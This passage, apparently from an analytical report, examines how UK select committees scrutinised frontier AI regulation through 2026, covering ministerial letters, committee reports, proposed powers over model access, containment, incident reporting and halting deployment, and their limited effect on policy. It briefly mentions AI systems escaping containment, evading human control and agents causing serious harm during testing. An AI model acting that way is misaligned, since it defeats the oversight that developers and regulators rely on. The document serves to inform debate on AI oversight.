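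This met most of what Onwurah had asked. McDonald described the assessment but did not enclose it. He also did not answer her most difficult question about ARIA, which was whether a conflict could ever be too serious to manage by having someone sit out certain decisions. He said the department had known about the job for a month and thought its safeguards adequate. Clifford himself decided to go, after the appointment had become public.

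Byrne had written to the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, about the same affair. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked six questions, including whether the government would publish its assessment and the advice behind it. He also complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation. McDonald's letter to Onwurah did not promise to publish the assessment and advice.

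McDonald left the AI safety questions to Narayan, who was to reply separately. Onwurah's committee does not appear to have published that reply by 6 December. Narayan's written statement of 7 September covers some of the same issues. It gives the government's assessment of the incidents and says ministers will consider whether cyber security standards need to change for AI systems that act on their own. It does not say what reporting requirements apply, whether developers test their models well enough, or whether voluntary commitments are sufficient. Unlike an oral statement in the House, a written statement gives MPs no chance to question the minister immediately.

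The reorganisation of government probably made scrutiny harder. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that, more than seven weeks after abolishing the technology department, ministers told Onwurah's committee they had still not settled where some of the department's functions would go. The committee then lost most of its remit four days before Narayan's answer was due, which left it much less able to press him for one.

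The two halves of the letter also required different kinds of answer. McDonald could answer the questions about Clifford by describing what officials had already done. Narayan could not say whether voluntary commitments were sufficient without announcing a decision the government had not made, or admitting that it had not made one.

#### Narayan's letter of 23 September

Narayan took a week to answer Byrne's letter about the government's approach to AI regulation (Narayan, 2026). He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject, but his denial covered only the week before, so Byrne could not tell from it whether ministers had discussed regulation in writing at some other time.

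The letter was prompt and courteous, but it gave Byrne no more information about whether ministers would legislate than the enclosed Times article did. Its statement that every intervention remained under consideration could have come from a government about to introduce a bill or from one that never intended to.

### Demanding government papers: the humble address

The House of Commons has a stronger way to get documents from ministers, called a humble address. This is a formal request to the monarch, who by convention directs ministers to give the House the requested papers. An MP proposes a motion describing the papers, and if the House agrees to it, ministers are bound to comply. Opposition parties usually propose these motions on days when they choose the subject for debate.

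A committee cannot order the release of most ministerial papers by itself, because its power to order documents does not cover papers that the House would have to seek from the Crown. The BIST Committee could ask the Cabinet Office for AISI's test results, but if ministers refused, a member would have to find time for a debate in the House and win a vote.

Ministers take these votes seriously. In November 2018 the House demanded the full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but the government published only a summary. On 4 December MPs found ministers in contempt by 311 votes to 293, and the government released the advice the next day. That government had no majority of its own. A government with a large majority can usually defeat a motion for papers unless its own MPs want them.

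The House can also have someone check sensitive papers before release. In February 2026 it demanded documents about Lord Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The motion sent any whose release might damage national security or foreign relations to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can read secret material. MPs could use the same arrangement for AISI's findings on a dangerous model. Developers might then show AISI less, so the House would do better to ask for a specific test report than for everything AISI holds.

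A humble address covers only documents the government holds, including copies that companies have supplied, because the monarch can direct ministers but not companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. If Anthropic had given AISI the unredacted METR report, MPs could ask for that copy. Otherwise they would need a committee to order someone in Britain who has the report to hand it over.

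## How committees turn evidence into recommendations on AI safety

Once a committee has its transcripts, letters and papers, its members have to agree in private on what the evidence shows and what the government should do. Four committees did this for AI between February 2024 and November 2026. The two that reported in 2024 thought existing regulators could mostly cope, while the two that reported in 2026 wanted new law.

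### Agreeing a report

When the hearings are over, the committee's staff usually write a short outline of possible conclusions for members to discuss. They then write a full text, known as the chair's draft, under the chair's direction. The chair has a lot of influence at this stage because busy MPs find it easier to accept a paragraph than to write a different one. Drafts are confidential, and leaking one can be a contempt of Parliament. The secrecy lets members change their minds without explaining themselves to reporters.

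The committee then meets formally to go through the draft paragraph by paragraph. Any member can propose an amendment. If someone objects, the members vote, and the formal minutes record how each one voted. The chair of a Commons committee votes only to break a tie. On the BIST Committee, this leaves six Labour members and four from other parties to vote, so Labour can win any vote if its members attend and vote together. The Joint Committee on Human Rights follows Lords procedure, under which the chair votes like everyone else and has no casting vote. It has six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and one crossbencher, a peer who belongs to no party. With everyone present, Labour members need support from at least one other member to win a vote.

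A member who opposes the whole draft report can propose an alternative. Committees do not publish minority reports, but their formal minutes include rejected drafts and amendments, so readers can see what the losing side wanted.

A committee's report carries less weight when its members are divided. In 2012 the Culture, Media and Sport Committee voted six to four to say that Rupert Murdoch was not a fit person to run a major international company. The four who voted against were all Conservatives, and one of them, Louise Mensch, said the report had lost much of its credibility because of that statement. Coverage of the report was mostly about the split, although members of all parties had agreed that Colin Myler and Tom Crone misled the committee.

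The BIST Committee seems to have avoided this. The formal minutes of *Guardrails for growth* take up a single page, which suggests that members agreed the report with few votes or none. But agreement may have made it less decisive. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes five approaches that "may be necessary":

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
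- a framework of digital rights
- criminal penalties for misusing models
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

The committee wants all five because each has limitations on its own, which is fair. Listing all five also lets members who want tougher criminal law sign the same report as members who want a duty on developers. The list leaves ministers to decide which comes first, and the committee asks them for a strategy explaining how the laws would fit together.

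Commons committees normally print conclusions in bold and recommendations in bold italics, then collect them at the end of the report, where the government can answer them one by one. Footnotes cite hearings and written submissions, but committees have no rules of evidence, so they can also rely on speeches, research and news stories. Readers can use the footnotes to find where a claim came from, but they still have to check whether anyone tested it.

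### The Lords report of February 2024

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from 41 witnesses in the second half of 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. One of its transcripts from that October, *Large language models* (2023), lists a typical panel, with no witnesses from AI developers. One witness came from the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, one from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and one from the industry body techUK.

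The committee's best-known conclusion was that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract ministers from more immediate problems. According to SCL's summary of the report, these included cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The government had partly conceded the point. A UK Parliament transcript records a government witness telling peers that much of the government's message had inevitably been about safety, because it had set up the AI Safety Institute and run the Bletchley summit. The witness wished it could give innovation equal emphasis.

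The committee took safety more seriously than headlines suggested. IT Pro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* led with the risk of missing an AI "goldrush", but the committee also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. It thought a disaster killing thousands of people in the UK was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out, and noted that there were no early warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable spread of dangerous capabilities.

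Those three years end in February 2027, and the forecast has held so far. But peers were judging models that mostly answered questions, and the incidents of summer 2026 were close to the warning signs they had said were missing.

The committee's other recommendations mainly aimed to strengthen existing regulators. techUK records that it wanted investigatory and sanctioning powers for some of them, common auditing methods, and a legal review of who is liable when AI causes harm. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that peers also wanted better governance and transparency in the technology department and AISI to guard against regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Two and a half years later, Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic while he chaired a public research agency raised a similar worry.

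### SITC's report of May 2024

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), on 23 May, the day after Rishi Sunak called a general election. Members had to finish before Parliament dissolved a week later.

In August 2023, SITC published an interim report setting out twelve challenges for AI governance, from bias and privacy to liability and existential risk. It wanted ministers to introduce a short AI bill in the next King's Speech. Its final report was more cautious. According to the press release on Wired-Gov, the committee now supported regulating AI through existing sector regulators, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if their powers had gaps.

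When AISI was about six months old, SITC said it was concerned by Politico's reports that some developers were not giving AISI their models to test before release, as Computer Weekly noted. The committee did not find that AISI lacked access, because it relied on Politico's reporting and did not establish which models were involved. It sensibly asked the next government for the facts, including whether AISI had requested changes to make models safer. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by an Australian law firm, adds that members were worried that AISI had no powers to compel access.

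SITC's remedy was weaker than such powers. In a statement quoted in Professional Security's *MPs on AI*, its chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing. Naming a company is quick and needs no Act of Parliament, but it works best when the company would be embarrassed to defend its reasons for refusing. In September 2026 it was widely known that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI, but the company could point out that the White House had asked it to.

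### The JCHR report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) took 14 months over its report. It held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions from academics, campaigners, lawyers, technology companies, regulators and others. It appointed Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at the University of Birmingham, as a specialist adviser.

Most of the harms it describes come from people using AI on other people. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. These problems do not require a frontier model, and many arise when an employer or prison service uses fairly simple software that it may not understand.

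The committee's argument still applies to frontier developers, who it thinks have too much freedom to pass legal responsibility to their customers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model is poorly placed to find a hidden bias in that model, but a rejected applicant may sue that company rather than the developer. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that use their models, and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions.

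The main recommendation from the Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) was a dedicated AI bill with a new regulator. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should set policy, monitor performance and have the "teeth" to enforce the rules (JCHR, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Woollacott (2026) stresses in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the proposal would cover the entire supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation using it.

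The committee also proposes prior approval for high-risk activities. It had learned in its February session with Narayan that the regulators it questioned lacked this power. Whether Britain should create it depends on how many products would need approval and how long each decision would take. A hospital trying to repair a security flaw could not wait three months for permission, but an employer who wanted to use a new system for dismissing staff probably could.

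### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The BIST Committee deals more directly with the models. The ten gaps it identifies concern what developers must show before releasing a model, how they must control it internally, and what happens when something goes wrong.

#### Acceptable risk

The committee starts by noting that there is no official definition of which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. It says the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should make these decisions. At present each developer makes them for itself, in documents it can rewrite, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

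Most of the other remedies depend on this one, because a regulator that orders a company to withdraw a model has to say what standard the model failed. But the standard will be hard to write, because nobody has records for frontier models comparable to the decades of records that engineers use to estimate the chance of a fatal railway accident. Ministers would probably do better to list what developers must rule out, such as substantial help for a novice making a biological weapon, than to set a maximum probability such as one in a million.

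#### Access, verification and evidence before release

The committee wants statutory powers of access to models, so that testing no longer depends on a developer's consent. British officials could have invoked such a power in September. But the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from London and Washington, and might well have obeyed their home government.

The committee treats independent verification as a separate gap because access does not guarantee that anyone will check what a company claims about its model. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days before the committee agreed its report, illustrates the problem because Anthropic could redact what METR published. A law could set minimum terms for such reviews, including who may see the full version.

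The committee also wants developers to produce evidence of safety before release, which its summary calls "safety-proof evidence". Taken literally, this would keep every new frontier model off the market, because AISI's directors told the Prime Minister in November that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work for more powerful systems. A more practical requirement would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already have to write them. The author of a safety case wants to conclude that the system is safe, so its reliability depends on the reviewer.

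#### Models that nobody has released

Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before selling them, often to write code or help with research. The committee found insufficient controls on this internal use, on training, and on containment (the barriers that keep a model out of systems it should not reach). In its chapter on the subject, the committee calls for containment to be enforceable.

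This gap matches the events that led to the inquiry more closely than any other. Narayan told MPs that all the summer's incidents arose in testing or development, so rules that applied only at release would not have covered any of them. It is also the hardest gap to close with a British law, because most of this work happens in the United States, where British inspectors have no right to enter a building. Google DeepMind, in London, is the main exception.

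#### Reporting incidents and stopping a model

The committee wants the law to make developers report serious incidents. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the EU has reporting duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. A British duty would therefore add little cost if ministers used similar definitions, and officials would learn of incidents directly from developers instead of from California or the press.

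The main difficulty is deciding which incidents developers must report. If they had to report every time an agent did something unexpected, the authorities would receive thousands of trivial reports, but if they had to report only actual harm, they could stay silent about an escape they happened to catch in time. Aviation regulators deal with this by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents, and by treating honest reports leniently so that people keep making them.

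The committee also recommends addressing the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment, under the heading "Power to stop". Halting a model that runs on its developer's own servers could mean ordering the company to cut off British customers. The power to restrict might be more useful, because a regulator could limit a model to vetted users, or switch off one dangerous function, without depriving a hospital of software it uses every day. A regulator would need to act within hours in an emergency, so Parliament would have to decide how quickly a company could appeal and whether the order would stand in the meantime.

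#### Irreversible release, liability and whistleblowers

None of these powers is much use once a developer has published a model's weights. The committee therefore wants stronger safeguards before what it calls irreversible release. The Lords committee had advised ministers in 2024 to treat the arguments for open and closed models with care, which is still good advice. Universities and small companies can study and adapt a model with open weights without paying a large American developer. But if researchers discover a month later that the model gives dangerous advice on making a virus, nobody can recall it, so it makes sense to require more testing before release.

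The committee's remaining gaps are liability and redress for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers. All four committees raised liability in some form, over almost three years. Under current law, someone harmed by AI may have to work out whether to sue the organisation that used the model, the company that adapted it or the company that trained it, and then prove fault in a system that its makers cannot fully explain. Clearer liability would also give developers a financial reason to be careful, without requiring a regulator to predict every danger. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and may not expect to still exist when the case is brought.

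### Who would hold the powers

Parliament could give these powers to AISI, which already has the technical staff, or to a separate regulator. The BIST Committee calls AISI's work "invaluable", says that voluntary cooperation has made it possible, and wants to protect and strengthen that cooperation. AISI's reliance on cooperation is a strong reason to give the powers to a separate regulator, because an engineer at a developer is more likely to admit a problem to a researcher who wants to understand it than to an official who can fine the company.

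The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* makes a similar case. It argues that AISI should become an independent technical body, at arm's length from ministers, and that regulatory powers would threaten its reputation for impartiality. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that AISI is already in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

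Keeping the regulator separate from AISI also has drawbacks. A new regulator would compete with AISI and the companies for a small number of experts, and might have to rely on AISI's tests for its decisions. Developers would soon realise that speaking frankly to AISI could lead to an order from the regulator. Parliament could limit this by specifying which findings AISI must pass on, for instance only those that show a serious and immediate danger.

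The JCHR also wants a new regulator, which its report treats as separate from AISI. But this regulator would have to deal with both discrimination by recruitment tools and dangerous capabilities in frontier models, and these jobs need different staff. A single body would be easier for the public to find and would reduce the gaps between regulators, though its senior managers might spend most of their time on daily complaints and neglect the risk of a disaster.

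### Two recommendations and the testimony behind them

The recommendation on model access has the clearest history. It goes back to 8 July, when Charlie Maynard got Narayan to admit that Britain could not stop a release. The Business and Trade Committee published the exchange. Maynard was still a member four months later when the committee, by then renamed, agreed *Guardrails for growth*.

In July, Narayan could reply that voluntary access was working. He could no longer rely on that answer after the interruption in September, and the committee raised the subject with the companies and AISI in October. The committee concluded in its report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

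This evidence is convincing but incomplete. Narayan's admission established what the law allows, and the White House's request showed that cooperation could fail. Neither addresses the objection that companies under a legal duty might share only what the law required. The committee could address this by relying on voluntary cooperation for most purposes and using the legal power only when a developer refuses.

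The recommendation on independent verification has two different sources. On 14 April the Business and Trade Committee put 22 questions to Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton. *Guardrails for growth* cites two of these questions in a footnote to its statement that the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of testing AI systems and vouching for them. The possibility of exports makes verification attractive to a committee whose main subject is business.

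The other source is distrust of the companies. The former OpenAI researchers added to it with their evidence in October, which Koopman reported. MPs could not test the researchers' allegations that afternoon, but the recommendation doesn't depend on those allegations, because any developer benefits when its product passes its own safety tests. Similarly, the law does not let large companies audit their own accounts.

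The two sources also conflict slightly. If verification becomes a profitable industry, its customers will be the developers, who may prefer a lenient assessor. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment. A British assurance industry built to export its services could not refuse payment, so it would need a regulator to approve assessors and perhaps assign them.

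### Would new rules slow growth?

The BIST Committee answers this objection by arguing that people and businesses will adopt AI widely only if they trust it, and that better control of the risks will increase trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could raise the UK's annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points over the next decade. According to the committee, that would mean up to £38 billion in extra output each year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

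Both "up to" sums correspond to the top of the range. The same arithmetic gives a little under £12 billion a year at the bottom. The estimates describe what AI might add to the economy, and ministers cannot use them to judge whether a particular rule would increase or reduce that amount.

Narayan accepted the committee's premise but drew the opposite conclusion about new law. He told the JCHR in February that the country would capture AI's benefits only if people adopted it with trust, and that too many people assumed a trade-off between innovation and safety, according to UK Parliament's transcript. Trust probably affects whether a hospital or a bank buys an AI system. It is less clear that customers would notice a rule about containment during training, or buy less without one. The better argument for such a rule is that it might prevent a serious accident, which could set back adoption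 for years.

The JCHR replies that its proposals need not compromise growth where AI can generate it safely. It quotes a witness as saying that "the only growth worth having is one that protects human rights". This is a reasonable moral position, but it will not persuade a minister who wants to know how many companies would leave. Sobel gave a more practical answer when he said that regulation should be proportionate and target the areas of greatest risk. For frontier models, this would confine the heaviest duties to a few very rich developers and spare the small British companies that use their products.

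### Can British law reach the developers?

The BIST Committee concedes this objection in the opening pages of its report, saying that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models outside UK jurisdiction. It is especially concerned that Chinese open-weight models could become widely embedded in the British economy, because they are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

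Jurisdiction limits some of the ten remedies less than others. Parliament can regulate foreign companies that sell to people in the UK, and already does under data protection law and the Online Safety Act. It could make incident reports and safety evidence a condition of selling a model in the UK, and fine a company's British business if it did not comply. A developer might respond by releasing its models later in Britain, or not at all. The UK is a valuable market but a small share of the world market, so a threat to delay or withhold models would be most credible if ministers asked for much more than California or the EU does.

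The UK would need American help to control AI training in California. The committee proposes addressing problems like this through an international convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It also thinks a strong British assurance industry would give the UK more influence over how AI develops. Byrne pressed Prime Minister Burnham on the subject at the end of November, and Burnham's answer centred on the G20.

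An international convention could in principle cover laboratories that British law cannot. But it would need the agreement of the United States and China, which have the most to lose from limits on their companies, and treaties usually take years to negotiate, even among willing countries. The committee was therefore right to recommend starting with domestic measures, which would cover only part of the risk but do not need American or Chinese agreement.

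### Why the committees reached different conclusions

The timing of the inquiries explains much of the difference. In early 2024, ministers could say that AISI was new, that the companies had just made promises at Bletchley, and that regulators needed time. In January 2025 the government agreed with SITC that AI needed its own legislation, as SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) records. When the JCHR and the BIST Committee reported, that legislation had still not appeared, and models could carry out long tasks on their own, including cyber attacks.

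But committees have not steadily become more worried as models improved. In August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted a bill. Nine months later, although models had become more capable, it settled for a promise to be ready with one. By then, the government had published its plans for existing regulators and set up the AI Safety Institute, and members may have thought it fair to see whether these worked.

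The JCHR and BIST reports recommend very different laws. The committees' remits explain this better than the publication dates, which were only nine weeks apart. A human rights committee looks for people whose rights have been violated, and finds them among prisoners, workers and women whose images appear in deepfakes, so it tends to ask who made the decision and how the victim can challenge it. The BIST Committee started from business and economic security, and became interested in whether a few companies could control their products. The JCHR had also stopped taking evidence before many of the year's high-profile developments, and acknowledged that it might have to return to the subject.

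The choice of witnesses reinforced these differences, because committees tend to invite people who know about the problem they already have in mind. The BIST Committee's opening panel in October included nobody known for arguing that fears of losing control of AI are overblown. The committee had heard from Lawrence, a well-known sceptic of such fears, in April, but the footnote to his session concerns the export of assurance. A sceptic on the October panel could have challenged Kokotajlo's claim that the industry's appetite for risk was catastrophically high, and readers of the report would have had more reason to trust a conclusion that survived the challenge.

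Different witnesses would probably not have changed every recommendation. Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still support mandatory incident reporting, since the reports would help to show whether they are right. The Lords committee dismissed apocalyptic fears but still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. The choice of witnesses matters most for the recommendations to create a power to halt a model and to require proof of safety before release. Either measure could keep a useful product from the public for months. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is, the question on which the committees' witnesses disagreed most.

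## What effect the hearings have had on UK AI policy

By 6 December 2026, no committee's call for a law on frontier AI had led to one. The government had moved towards the committees' position on some points, proposing a clause on AI for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the Prime Minister had endorsed incident reporting and independent checks. But ministers usually had other reasons to act, and work on some of their decisions had probably begun before the hearing that might seem to have prompted them.

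### How researchers measure influence

The largest study of the question is *Selective Influence* (2011), by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London. They worked with Commons staff to follow seven departmental committees from 1997 to 2010, and interviewed more than 50 people in Parliament and government. According to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the work, select committees produced almost 1,500 reports in those years. These contained almost 40,000 conclusions and recommendations, about 19,000 of them aimed at central government.

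Select committees cannot make ministers do anything, but Benton and Russell found that ministers accepted about 40% of their recommendations and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for large ones, but the government still implemented a third of those calling for significant changes in policy, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *House of Commons select committees influence policy by 'generating fear'*.

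That rate is a poor guide to frontier AI. Only about a fifth of the recommendations concerned flagship policies, whereas the AI committees want new laws and a new regulator. The figures also come from a period of Labour government, before the House elected committee chairs. And a count cannot show who had an idea first, since ministers readily accept recommendations to do what they already plan.

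Benton and Russell themselves warned that counting misses what may be the main effect, which they called "generating fear". Ministers and senior officials ask themselves how a decision would look if a committee examined it, and sometimes make a better one, but nobody can count the bad decisions this prevents. The effect is probably weaker on AI companies, whose senior engineers in California have little reason to expect a committee to summon them.

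The Institute for Government studied three committees in the 2010–15 Parliament, using more than forty interviews. It identified six sources of influence and advised committees to spend more time on the "softer" ones. In *Select committees under scrutiny*, it also said that committees and departments too often treated each other as "the enemy", and that the Commons system was not set up to learn from the impact of individual committees.

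The one attempt to fix this since came in 2020, when the Health and Social Care Committee commissioned a panel of independent experts to evaluate the government's progress on selected promises, starting with maternity care, mental health and cancer. *Enhancing the Scrutiny Role of Select Committees* (2024), a *Parliamentary Affairs* article, describes how little attention such promises usually get once ministers have made them. A similar panel could be useful for AI, where the government has made several promises and kept few of them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said it will track recommendations and commitments itself, though it has many other subjects to cover.

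### The AI bill that never came

In August 2023, SITC called for a short AI bill that would mainly have required existing regulators to take account of the government's AI principles. Ministers had already said they expected to introduce this duty. Rishi Sunak said in October that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the King's Speech in November contained no such bill.

Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules came just over two weeks after SITC published its final report in 2024, but the committee is unlikely to have changed the party's policy. Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had already told the BBC in February that a Labour government would replace voluntary testing agreements with a statutory code. Labour also wanted duties on developers, whereas SITC's bill had been about regulators. The committee may still have made legislation seem more respectable, because a Conservative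 former minister chaired it.

The King's Speech of July 2024 made a weaker commitment than the manifesto. In the passage Rijo quotes, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and the speech did not list an AI bill. Kyle, by then Secretary of State, said in November that a law would come the following year and make the companies' testing agreements binding. In January 2025 the government told SITC that it agreed AI needed its own legislation.

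Weeks later, newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration. By June 2025 Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but not before 2026. It never appeared, and in September 2026 Narayan told Byrne that Andy Burnham's new government was still keeping its options open.

A researcher using Benton and Russell's method could record SITC's recommendation as accepted but not implemented. The acceptance still mattered because it put on record that ministers thought existing law was inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights quoted the 2024 pledge when it called for an AI bill in September 2026, so ministers now have the harder task of explaining why they abandoned their own policy, rather than why they rejected someone else's.

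### AISI's access to new models

In May 2024, SITC also raised the problem of companies withholding models from AISI. The law Kyle promised would have dealt with this, but by early 2026 ministers were defending the voluntary arrangement. They then had to rescue the arrangement when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back.

Narayan (2026) gave the government's account in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons. Ministers had worked for several weeks with the companies and the US government to save AISI's access. The talks included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. Narayan said AISI was now testing the latest models but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the statement did not show whether AISI had the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

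Narayan made the statement on 12 October, the day before AISI and all three companies were due to appear before the BIST Committee. Ministers would have preferred to settle the matter before MPs could ask about it, and this may be a small example of the fear that Benton and Russell described. But ministers wanted the access back anyway, and it was Washington that decided to restore it. Parliament had also just returned from its autumn break, so a statement that week was likely with or without a hearing. At most, the committee affected when and how ministers announced the news.

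Access is also the clearest example of ministers meeting a recommendation in practice without accepting it. Committees asked for access that a developer could not withdraw, and AISI has since regained access, but on the same terms as before.

### The Lords and the turn towards growth

In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee told ministers to worry less about catastrophe and more about opportunities and immediate security risks. A year later, the government's policy looked a lot like that advice. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which Matt Clifford made 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

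However, the peers had addressed their report to Sunak's government, and it was Labour that made these changes. Kyle had commissioned the plan within weeks of Labour's victory because the new government had made economic growth its first priority. Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, already knew about the opportunities without the Lords' report.

The change of name had a more immediate cause in Britain's relations with the United States. Kyle announced it days after the US Vice-President, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. A body with "security" in its title was easier to defend in Washington, and the government was also trying to attract American investment.

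Ministers also did not do quite what the peers had asked. Clifford's plan recommended that the government continue to support and expand AISI. After its name changed, AISI kept studying whether models could help people make chemical and biological weapons, but Kyle said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It therefore dropped some of the less dramatic harms while still working on some of the catastrophic ones. There is little reason to think the committee caused the change, but it may have made the change easier to defend, because ministers could point to a cross-party report that favoured a better balance.

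Policy has since moved back, although the Lords committee's report has not changed. This suggests that ministers respond mainly to what models do and what the US government wants, and that a committee has most influence when it reports while one of these is changing.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The main legal change ministers have proposed since the hearing is in a bill that already existed, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In his statement of 12 October, Narayan said the government was considering how the bill could protect essential services from AI cyber attacks and loss of control. He mentioned ways to identify and report near misses. He also announced plans for a team to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and said ministers would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims.

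The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, six days after the hearing. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that this narrow-sounding clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse. On her reading, a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

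If Smith is right, the clause would meet part of the BIST Committee's demand for statutory access, including for models built in California. But it would cover a developer only once an essential service used its model, which normally happens after release. AISI would still need the developer's consent to test a model that nobody had yet bought.

#### Whether the hearing led to the clause

The hearing is unlikely to have produced the clause, although the dates suggest it did. Officials would normally need weeks to draft such a clause and agree it with other departments, so they had almost certainly started before 13 October. They admitted to MPs that day that ministers had not settled their overall approach. That may have been true, but at least one measure was probably close to ready.

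The summer's incidents gave ministers a stronger reason to act, and peers as well as the committee were pressing them to do so. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in early September that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The bill was passing through the Lords, so peers could vote to amend it, which no select committee can do. In October they defeated the government twice, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026), voting for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security.

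Smith objects that Parliament had too little time to consider the clause. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. Her complaint is fair, particularly because a committee with months of relevant evidence had just opened an inquiry and could have taken evidence on the text.

Her other objection is that regulation delays new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no law on frontier safety when its delays happened, so other rules or commercial choices must have caused them. The clause might add to the delays, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from these figures.

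#### A closer match

Another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, is more likely to have influenced the bill. In a report published on 16 November, it said the bill was too limited and urged ministers to widen it, according to Martin. Many observers had already complained that the bill left out most of the public sector. Two weeks after the report, the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment committing the government to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

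Even in this case, other pressures on ministers supported the committee's position. Attackers had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI. Peers had also voted for reviews of the legislation in October. The committee still got less than it wanted, because ministers promised only to consider covering government services.

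The bill had not become law at the end of November, when the Prime Minister's Office said the government "will pass" it. So MPs and peers could still change or remove the AI clause.

### Replies to the 2026 reports

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September, and the government missed the two-month deadline of 14 November to respond. Campaign groups including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and the 5Rights Foundation wrote to Burnham to complain. They also asked for an AI bill, an independent regulator and ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed. The campaign group Open Rights Group posted the letter on 1 December as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). It still included the complaint about the missing response, which suggests that ministers had not yet replied.

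Late replies are common and do not mean that ministers will reject the report. The government may want to answer both 2026 reports together, since each asks for legislation and its answer to one will limit what it can say to the other. But the delay hurts the committee, because newspapers covered the report in September and a response in the new year will get much less attention.

Ministers have in effect already answered one of the committee's recommendations. Rijo notes that the committee wanted to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control. Its chair, Alex Sobel, was also campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support him. The day after the committee's report came out, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No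 10 says no* that the government had said a ban was not the right approach.

The government's reply to the BIST Committee's *Guardrails for growth* is not due until 18 January 2027. Ministers have neither ruled out nor promised a dedicated AI law. The only bill in the Prime Minister's announcement of 30 November is on cyber security.

### The Prime Minister's four principles

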